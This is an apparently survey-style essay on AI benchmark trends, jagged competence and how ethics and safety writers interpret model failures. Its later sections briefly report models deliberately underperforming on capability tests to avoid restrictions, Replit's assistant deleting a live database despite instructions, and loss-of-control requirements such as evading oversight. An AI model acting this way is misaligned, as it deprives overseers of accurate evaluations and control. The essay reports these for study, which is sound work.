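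Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, performance on many tasks depends on one underlying ability, so a model that improves at one task improves at the others. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark data would look nearly the same in either world. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect.

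Strong correlations therefore do not refute the argument from mechanism. In a contingent world, averages would keep rising as long as developers could afford the data and computing power, but the gains would carry over little to tasks that nobody had trained for. Epoch suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. Perturbation studies come close to this, but most vary familiar school problems.

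Other analyses disagree about how many abilities underlie models' scores. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds that tests that are trivial for people but hard for models do not fit on a single scale of difficulty, and tries four skill axes instead. If models have several distinct abilities, a single average could still rise, but it would be a poor guide to which tasks a model can do.

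### How past predictions turned out

Critics have been publishing failures for long enough that we can check whether newer models still fail. In *My Bet*, Alexander argued in 2022 that better models would solve the tasks that critics said models couldn't do. He reran six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020, and a newer version got four right.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that testing only old failures can reveal improvement but not decline. An unchanged model that got each prompt right 45% of the time would still solve at least four of six earlier failures about a quarter of the time. When Davis and Marcus reran 80 examples from their original set, the success rate was 50%, compared with 45% in 2020, a difference well within chance. The newer version also failed some examples that GPT-3 had gotten right in 2020. For example, the 2020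 version correctly answered that seven frogs remain on a log if two of six leave and three join, but the 2022 version answered five.

Later models did much better on problems that earlier models had failed. The forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 solved 15 problems that GPT-3 had failed. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on these well-known examples, and another replied that GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of reworded ones. Benjamin Todd (2025), in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, describes the same thing happening with Marcus's earlier list for GPT-2. When Marcus then published mistakes by GPT-4o, Todd gave the same questions to o1, a reasoning model that was already available, and it made none of those mistakes.

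Alexander's test of compositionality provides a longer record on fixed questions. A reader, Vitor, had objected that solving compositionality would require human-level AI, and in June 2022 the two bet $100 on five prompts. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the bird is holding a key in its mouth. A prompt counted as solved if at least one of ten images was right in every detail, and Alexander would win if three prompts were solved by June 2025.

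| Date | Model | Prompts solved | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Outside evaluators |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Outside evaluators |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the bet's judge |

In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander admits that he first declared victory in September 2022, when he counted three successes and the outside evaluators counted one, so even a clear rule left room for wishful grading. The prompts had also been public for three years. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander answered the charge of contamination by pointing out that GPT-4o also solved new prompts of about the same difficulty. He had already conceded that it still failed a more complicated one, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball,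 a newspaper and a raven holding a key.

Predictions that a particular task would need a new kind of AI have therefore done badly, but the broader prediction that new models would still have many failures has done better. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus offered in 2022 to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Researchers later found plenty, including mistakes in base-9 addition. The reversal curse has lasted into 2026 in a milder form, reasoning models still fail on large puzzles, and the best models make occasional mistakes on questions chosen for being easy. Marcus has since predicted that counterexamples in compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

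That prediction could come true even if the trend did not slow, because it requires only that some failures remain. A better test would measure how hard failures are to find. If critics recorded every prompt they tried, including the ones the model got right, they could compare the number of attempts per failure across models. Marcus accepts the principle, since he expects failures to become much harder to find as AI approaches human generality.

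### The 50% bar

Marcus has also challenged the trend by arguing that its standard of success is too low. Responding to METR's chart in May 2026, he pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% time horizon does not measure reliable performance, and that there is plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks at 80% or 95% success.

METR's curve shows how much the bar matters. If h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the horizon at any other success rate q is

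h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

With GPT-5's β of about 0.8, the 99% horizon is about 1/312 of the 50% horizon. To complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time, a model with the same β would need a 50% horizon of about 312 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. The 50% horizon is therefore far too optimistic a measure for someone who cannot check a model's work.

Under the formula, the horizons at every success rate double at the same rate as long as β stays the same. Marcus notes that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape as the 50% one. A fall in β would make the reliable horizons grow more slowly, and nobody has enough data at 99% to rule that out. His objection is a strong one against treating the 50% horizon as a measure of dependable work, but not against the claim that models are improving.

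He also doubts that software tasks represent work in general. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a related criticism of METR's original study, in which no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which was closer to real work. This low success rate means that the headline horizon overstated what those models could do outside the test, but a low rate at one date does not show that success on messy tasks has stopped rising.

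Marcus attributes much of the recent improvement to conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that check answers. That may be true of coding agents, but it cannot explain o1-mini's gains on the edited competition problems, where the researchers did not allow code, or the 96% to 98% that leading models scored on Humanity's First Exam without code or web search.

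His most useful prediction was that Claude Mythos would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. A much higher score would count against his view that gains in software do not extend to other jobs. A low score would support that view only if later models also failed to improve on the index while their scores elsewhere kept rising.

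## Uneven competence and its causes

Marcus expects AI models to keep getting better at software without improving nearly as much at other jobs. Average scores could then rise for years while large gaps remained. People now use this idea of jagged competence to explain surprising failures, from misread clocks to the car-wash question. The idea began as a description of how management consultants fared with GPT-4, and it may name these failures without explaining them.

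### From the jagged frontier to jagged intelligence

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group employees to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to how to write prompts.

One part of the experiment had 18 tasks based on developing and marketing a new shoe. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. For the other part, the researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. Consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on its brands, and the interviews contained details that changed what the figures seemed to show. About 84% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

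The researchers concluded that AI has a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that it can do some tasks but not others that seem about as difficult. But they measured consultants working with a model, so the losses partly reflect the consultants' trust in a convincing wrong answer. The study also used only one task chosen to defeat GPT-4, so it can't show how common such tasks are. A peer-reviewed journal published the study in March 2026, two and a half years after the first version appeared (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026), but the results still describe GPT-4.

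Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote about "jagged intelligence" in a post on 25 July 2024, *Jagged Intelligence*. He observed that models could solve complex mathematics problems but couldn't correctly tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and that GPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier". According to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants study, replied within minutes with a link to the study, and Karpathy wondered whether he had come across the phrase there.

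Karpathy also contrasted models with people, whose abilities he described as highly correlated and improving together from birth to adulthood. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute took the contrast further in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), arguing that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Metz (2026) brought the term "jagged intelligence" to newspaper readers in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*.

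Some of Mitchell's evidence is weaker than the rest. Apple's kiwi problem may have been ambiguous, and GPT-4's much lower scores on programming problems published after its training suggest contamination more than uneven ability. Epoch AI also found that models with high scores on one benchmark tend to have high scores on others. This doesn't contradict Mitchell, because a new model can beat an old one at two similar tasks and still be far better at one than the other. GPT-4, for example, was far better at adding in base 8 than in base 9.

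Stanford University's 2026 AI Index also adopted the phrase "jagged frontier". According to R&D World, the best models scored 93% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2% for human experts. On PaperArena, which is closer to research work, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for PhD-level experts. Research tasks are usually longer than exam questions, so a lower model score alone would not be surprising, but human experts scored about as high on PaperArena as on GPQA.

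### Rare tasks and rare answers

The best-tested explanation for this unevenness is that models do better when a task or its answer is common in training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word would do better with common text, even on tasks where frequency should make no difference.

One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with another a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "Well" into "Jryy". Moving back 12 places is no harder than moving back 13, but the 13-place cipher is over 100 times more common on the internet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but when given the same sentence in the 12-place cipher, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

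Bayes' rule shows why a wrong answer might come out as fluent English:

p(sentence | code) ∝ p(code | sentence) × p(sentence)

The first factor on the right is how well a sentence fits the code, and the second is how common that sentence is. Frequency matters only when decoding is unreliable, because with exact decoding only the correct sentence fits. If the correct sentence fits 100 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more common, the wrong one is ten times more probable.

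The table gives some of GPT-4's scores, in percent.

| Task | What varied | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97 | 53 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Frequency of the variant | 42 | 23 |
| Encode with a 13-place shift | Probability of the input | 21 | 11 |

These comparisons are convincing because the steps stay the same while the frequency changes. But they cover only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and McCoy and colleagues did not address the effects of training after next-word prediction. A reasoning model can write out each letter and shift it separately, which should make it less dependent on familiar sentences.

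### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

Researchers rarely know exactly what is in a large model's training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided that problem by training a language model from scratch on only the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

The model's vocabulary had 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and one for the end of the game. Each training example gave the starting board in 16 tokens and then listed the tile that moved at each step. Bhatia generated a million random boards and solved them all with a conventional algorithm.

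He then tested the model on 3,000 new boards. It reproduced the algorithm's exact moves on 2,996, solved two others by a different route and failed on two. It can't have memorized the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it played a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

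Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set most likely had no starting board that easy.

Training had in a sense covered the easiest position a million times, because every solution passes through it just before the last move. But in those solutions the position came at the end of a long list of moves, not directly after the 16 tokens that describe the starting board. As with the reversal curse, the model could use what it had learned only in the order it had learned it.

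Puzzle difficulty depends on the number of moves for a person, but on similarity to the training examples for this model. The model would score 99.9% on a benchmark of 3,000 random boards, which would have only about a 0.1% chance of including a board within 20 moves of the solution. The experiment shows that gaps in training data are enough to cause uneven competence. Adding easy boards to the training set would probably fix this model's failure, but frontier models learn from far more varied data, so their failures may have other causes.

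### Tasks that a program can check

Developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that this is why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming, where a program can check a final answer or run a piece of code as often as the developer likes. By contrast, it may take years to learn whether a business strategy worked. Planning a child's summer involves dates, reviews and which camps their friends are going to, and these are hard to combine into a reward.

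Some results fit her argument. Grok 4 did far worse on olympiad proofs than on competitions that require only a final answer, and models have struggled to design useful AI evaluations for METR. But writing olympiad proofs and designing new tests are also harder tasks. Mathematics and code have other advantages, including plenty of training text and developers who spend heavily on them.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, formalize a broader version of the argument. They treat training as a limited number of updates to the model, and prove that if the updates stay concentrated on a few abilities, the gains must be uneven. In their theory, more training on a narrow goal does not necessarily remove the unevenness, but directing some updates to neglected abilities can revive them. The proof applies to their theoretical account of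 training, and in real training, improving one ability may improve others more than the theory assumes. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with rewards for checkable tasks and one without, and compare their progress on tasks that no program can grade.

### Weak vision

In Toner's example from 2024, models that correctly answered about half of GPQA's science questions struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. Later models still did badly at reading clocks, and most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam were visual.

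Poor vision can also make models fail at tasks that seem to have little to do with it. In AI Village, a project that gives models a computer and a goal, Gemini tried to sell merchandise online and reported that the publish button did not respond. Toner relays the organisers' explanation that the button worked but Gemini was not clicking it properly. Poor vision may be one reason METR found much shorter time horizons for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

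Many errors occur in vision, but that weakness needs an explanation too. The version of Metz's article in The Indian Express says that the internet contains comparatively little about the physical world. If so, poor vision is partly another case of missing training data.

### Whether "jagged" explains anything

Almost any mixture of successes and failures can be called "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* correctly describes the errors as local and hard to foresee, but a user who knows that a model is jagged still can't tell which prompts will cause errors.

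*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several uses of the word "jaggedness": uneven results across tasks, larger models that do worse than smaller ones, extra reasoning that lowers accuracy, and performance that collapses as problems get harder. Each of these could have a different cause.

The proposed causes do make predictions that could turn out false.

| Cause | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
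|---|---|---|
| Rare in training text | Lower accuracy on rare versions of equally hard tasks | Equal accuracy on common and rare versions |
| Answers hard to check | Slower gains where no program can grade answers | Equal gains there without extra training |
| Weak vision | Correct answers once someone describes the picture in words | The same errors with a full description |

The car-wash question fits none of them well. It has no picture, its words are common, and a program could easily grade the answer.

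Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, argues that "jagged" only describes a model's competence until researchers know which intermediate steps a task needs and whether the model carries them out. To find out in a simple case, Tsiokos trained small networks on an artificial task. Each board put four weights into five slots, and the network had to predict the next board's category. The correct probabilities depended on the total in the first slot and on a switch set on or off by earlier boards.

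A simple classifier could read the first slot's total from a network's internal activity 97% to 98% of the time, but the other totals only 5% to 10%. The networks had learned the part of the addition they needed and little of the rest. Their average error was tiny, but after some constructed sequences their probabilities were off by about 0.25, as far as they would be with the switch reversed. They still failed in some cases when given the exact totals, so gaps in the addition were only part of the cause. It is unknown whether larger models work the same way.

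### Measuring a profile of abilities

One claim behind the word can be tested without knowing the cause: that models' abilities are more uneven than people's. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues compared models with people across ten areas drawn from a theory of human intelligence, and found that the models were especially weak at storing long-term memories. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to reduce such a profile to one number. For each task, they calculate

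z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

and limit the result to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme score does not dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of zero.

Their example uses AIME 2025 and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles.

| Model | AIME 2025, z | ARC-AGI-1, z | J |
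|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. J fell because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on the exam. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to show that Gemini became smoother overall.

J also depends on which people the models are compared with. The AIME scores come from strong mathematics students, while the ARC scores come from internet workers. If ordinary adults had taken the AIME, both models would probably reach the limit of 3, and J would be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one. The limit also makes it harder to track future models, because J is zero once a model is more than three standard deviations above people on every task, however uneven its lead.

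### Whether the gaps will close

People who expect the gaps to close usually argue that general progress will fill them, or that AI systems will eventually do AI research and fix their own weaknesses. Some gaps have closed quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, came out in March 2026, and the best model scored under 1%. François Chollet, who created it, told Metz that AI has many skills but no general intelligence. In September the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. Other gaps may exist only because the model lacks a tool. R&D World describes a man who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time his run, stopped the timing after a few seconds, and was told he had taken over ten minutes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the voice model had no way to start a timer.

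Toner expects unevenness to last, though she thinks AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks. Besides the difficulty of checking answers, she gives three reasons:

- Context: a model can read an entire code base as text. A colleague of hers who manages research grants has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to call for an exception.
- Adversaries: a scientist's assistant works with people who want it to succeed, but a military system faces people who want it to fail.
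- Physical work: her husband, a chemist, builds and adjusts his own equipment, and she doubts that a model without such experience could give him good advice over a video call.

All three are plausible, but she supports them with examples instead of measurements. They would look wrong if models improved as fast at jobs like grant management as at programming.

Even a few remaining gaps could matter a great deal for automation. Mollick argues in *The Shape of AI* that a system works only as well as its worst component. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and a model succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them and 50% on the tenth. Its average is 94%, but if the errors are independent, it completes the whole job only 46% of the time:

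0.99^9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.46

Perfecting the nine strong steps would raise the overall success rate to just 50%, while improving the weak step to 99% would raise it to 90%. A person could also take over the weak step, and Toner expects such combinations of people and AI to remain useful for a long time. Even the 90% is optimistic because, as Mitchell adds, most jobs are more than a list of separate tasks, and workers have to see how the tasks fit together and adapt when something changes.

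The two sides often mean different things by "gap". A model can remain very uneven after its weakest skill has passed the human average, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the two-task example. Toner could then be right that AI is still jagged even if, as her opponents say, the weak skill no longer prevents automation. Automating a particular job depends on whether the model's weakest necessary skill is good enough, which neither an average score nor J measures.

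Morris and colleagues suggest that very jagged systems will mostly complement workers, while smoother ones may have little effect on employment until they become cheaper than people, and then replace workers quickly. In the ten-step job, years of progress on the nine strong steps would similarly have little effect on how often the model finished the job, but one improvement to the tenth step would nearly double the completion rate.

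## How AI ethics and AI safety writers read the same failures

Writers on AI ethics and AI safety tend to draw different lessons when a leading model fails an easy question. Ethics writers usually start from harm from systems already in use, such as discrimination or false accusations. Safety writers usually start from risks that grow as systems become more capable, such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control. A model too unreliable for an office job can still be good enough at one task to help someone do serious damage.

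*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and phrases such as "catastrophic risks" and "backdoor attacks" almost only in the safety papers. About 95% of the papers hardly engaged with the other field.

People are harder to sort into ethics and safety than papers are. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same group, but that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The 51% may be too high, because one stray keyword could put an author in this mixed category. Other researchers belong to neither group. GSM-Symbolic and MATH-Perturb, for example,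 are studies of mathematical reasoning, not of ethics or safety.

### Fluent text and general benchmarks

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors made one of the best-known ethics arguments about language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that models learn patterns in text without any access to its meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to text that a person wrote to communicate. In slides on the paper, Bender wrote, "Coherence is in the eye of the beholder". A fluent answer can therefore lead people to trust a model with tasks it cannot do.

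Perturbation studies support the warning about readers. Someone who watches a model solve a competition problem would expect it to change methods when a small edit to the problem requires it, but models often didn't.

The studies provide less support for the claim that models have no access to meaning. The reasoning models in MATH-Perturb kept over 80% of their original scores on the hard edits, so they were doing more than repeating old solutions. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, has also narrowed the claim. According to the forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she now says that "AI systems" do not count as stochastic parrots. Still, people can trust a system too much even if it understands some of what it writes.

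In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues compared general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They criticised ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, because researchers treated scores on them as progress towards vision or language understanding in general. In the 1980s, researchers developed shared tests for specific jobs such as speech recognition and could check whether each test resembled the job, but no one can make that check for "understanding".

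Raji and Bender's team did not deny that benchmarks are useful, but *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls many of them "largely useless". It cites Bean and colleagues' finding that more than half of 445 benchmarks relied on contested definitions or had no definition at all. That verdict goes too far, because researchers can still compare how two models do on the same questions even when a missing definition makes it unclear what a score means.

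### Systems that people use although they do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with the case of Brian Russell to show what happens when an agency uses a system that does not work. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people, including Russell, for unemployment benefit fraud. Russell, who had two young children, had to file for bankruptcy. The state cleared him two years later.

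They started from a public database of over 800 incidents and narrowed it to 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technical failure had caused harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- Impossible tasks: no system could do what the product promises, such as detecting criminality from a face.
- Engineering failures: the developers made mistakes in design or construction, or left out safety features.
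- Failures after deployment: the system breaks down when conditions change or someone attacks it.
- Communication failures: the seller overstates what the system can do.

Perturbation studies look for the kind of weakness that causes failures after deployment, and a company that advertises an inflated benchmark score is overstating what its system can do. But the researchers selected cases in which something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often deployed systems fail. MIDAS was also not a language model, so its errors are not evidence of how accurate current models are. The case matters because the errors harmed individuals such as Russell, whom a good average score would not have helped.

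Raji and Kumar's team also conclude that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market, because it has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks.

### Capability without reliability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that a capable model may still make a poor product. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points to a large gap between models and products, and notes that we cannot tell from testing a model whether a product built on it is useful.

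Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured part of that gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail.

One of their 12 measures is how consistently a model succeeds or fails at the same task. If it succeeds on a share p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

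(2p − 1)²

This gives 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, more in customer service than on the general tasks. Most models handled tool failures well, but rewording the instructions hurt their performance more. Newer models' average confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but on the general tasks their confidence had not become noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

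The consistency score can fall when a model improves. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its score drops from 0.64 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps partly because smaller models fail the same tasks every time. The slow improvement is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. It was also measured on only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what people use agents for.

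Their practical argument doesn't depend on this score. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but would be unacceptable working alone. As an example of what can happen when no one is checking, they cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. On this view, a system's worst performance matters most because its failures harm the people who encounter them.

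### Why occasional success can be dangerous

Safety writers see the same uneven abilities but worry about the tasks that AI systems do best. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. Such a system could still be dangerous if it can provide harmful information about weapons. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

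Suppose a system succeeds half the time. If a government used it for 1,000 benefit decisions, about 500 would be wrong. But if an attacker uses it to break into a computer and can try ten times, the chance that at least one attempt works is

1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%

The next table gives the same calculation for other success rates, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Success on one attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
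|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |

The middle column shows pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and the last shows pass^10, the chance that all ten succeed. A system with a 10% success rate would be useless for deciding benefits claims, but it would give an attacker who can try ten times roughly a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

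The benefits office can't solve its problem by running the system ten times, because it doesn't know which of the ten answers is right. Much of the difference between the two cases is that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, because they get into the computer.

Retrying helps less when success depends on the target. If the system always succeeds against half of all computers and never against the rest, ten attempts on one computer are no better than one. An attacker who doesn't care which computer they break into can still try another, but a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

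Attacks with many steps depend even more on feedback. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the system gets each one right half the time. An attacker who can check each step, and try it up to ten times, will complete the attack 99% of the time. One who can try the whole attack ten times, but learns only at the end of each attempt whether it worked, will succeed only about 1% of the time. A novice who cannot tell good instructions from bad ones is in this weaker position, so a model's unreliability gives some protection against misuse.

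### What a failed test means for safety

A low score can also hide a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models have also become better at recognizing when they are being tested. A model that fails to produce a working attack may therefore lack the ability, or it may have an ability that the testers did not bring out.

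Unpredictable failure is itself a hazard, especially when a system acts on its own. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that was in effect a perturbation study. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, then moved the coin. The agent ignored it and went to the old place. A reader interested in capability might conclude that the agent had never learned to collect coins. Safety researchers notice that it still moved competently, but towards the wrong goal, and that greater competence would make such a mistake more dangerous.

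Loss of control differs from misuse because it would require many abilities at once. According to Bengio and colleagues, a system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and keep people from stopping it. A serious weakness in any of these could make the system fail. In February 2026, the group judged that AI systems did not have these abilities at the necessary level, partly because agents lost track of longer tasks. Failures on long tasks are therefore evidence against an imminent loss of control, but they offer little reassurance about attacks that need only one success.

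### People who fit neither group

Marcus doubts that language models reason reliably, but he wants governments to regulate them. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems should go through a safety review before wide release, as new drugs do, and that an agency should monitor them afterwards.

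These positions are compatible. A drug regulator can require a trial without believing that the drug works. A system that makes frequent mistakes can do a lot of harm if millions of people rely on it. Marcus shares the ethics writers' doubts about capability, but many people who fear that AI will become too capable also demanded the pause he supported.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also hard to classify as ethics or safety writers. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and doubt that it will soon transform the world. Yet Kapoor helped write the International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to it alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of extreme risks from AI. An earlier edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), includes the classification of failures that Raji and Kumar's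 team developed from cases like MIDAS.

### Disagreements about facts

Evidence could settle the part of the dispute that is about what AI can do now or will be able to do soon. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay in Asterisk from November 2025 by Narayanan, Kapoor and several people who expect much faster change, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly surpass people.

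Both sides thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also agreed that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, because a system that does well on average can do worse than any person in the worst case. Both therefore accept that AI may fail surprisingly at easy tasks, but they disagree about how large the gap is between benchmark scores and real work, and how long it will last. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think developers will probably fix such failures within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

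They also disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, which would make arguments from its current limits "moot". Today's failures cannot refute this prediction, because it is about future systems, and a rising benchmark average is not enough to establish it. A better test would measure whether AI speeds up research as a whole or whether the steps it cannot do limit the overall pace.

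In 2022, Raji and Kumar's team argued on factual grounds that fears of losing control of AI were extremely premature. They said that anyone who thinks AI will work too well must first assume that it works at all. This is a fair objection to scenarios that require broad competence, and it fit the systems they studied. It is much weaker against concerns about misuse, where one strong ability may be enough. Their cases also end in 2021, before the models that most perturbation studies tested.

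### Disagreements about priorities

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about what to do first. Suppose everyone accepts that one system wrongly denies benefits to 500 people a year, and that another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping someone kill a million. The second system's expected death toll is 1,000 a year, but a government cannot decide from that figure alone how to compare certain harm to known people with a small chance of catastrophe, and perturbation studies cannot settle the question either.

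Roytburg and Miller describe an argument on each side. Ethics writers object that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI is harming now, many of them in marginalized groups. Critics of AI ethics reply, from an engineering perspective, that calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague to put into practice. Either complaint can be fair in a given case, but neither affects whether a model failed a test.

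Disagreements about facts and disagreements about priorities are easy to confuse because people's priorities often affect which facts they publicise. Someone who worries most about false fraud accusations has a reason to publicise models' failures, while someone who worries most about cyberattacks has a reason to publicise their successes. Each can then think the other is wrong about what models can do, even though they are mostly looking at different tasks.

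### Policies that both readings support

AI ethics and AI safety writers both want better evidence from tests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked more closely at the 163 papers that engaged with or drew on the other field. About three quarters of the papers from each field discussed what evaluations can establish about safety. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model coded the papers and the researchers did not check its coding independently.

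If testers run each task ten times and publish every result, a benefits office can see on how many tasks the system was right every time, and a security agency can see on how many it succeeded at least once. But the two need different test conditions. A test for benefit decisions should use real claims and ordinary staff. A test for dangerous abilities should give the model expert prompts, good tools and many attempts, because a determined attacker would do the same.

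Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum standards for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use, with stricter standards where nobody reviews its work. They warn against using a good reliability score to justify early release, because an agent can consistently pursue the wrong goal. The coin-collecting agent would probably have passed any reliability test that left the coin in its usual place.

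The joint essay in Asterisk also supports independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a requirement that developers explain their safety measures. Its writers agree that current AI should not autonomously control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making. One reader might support that rule because the AI could make an absurd mistake, and another because it could competently pursue a goal nobody intended.

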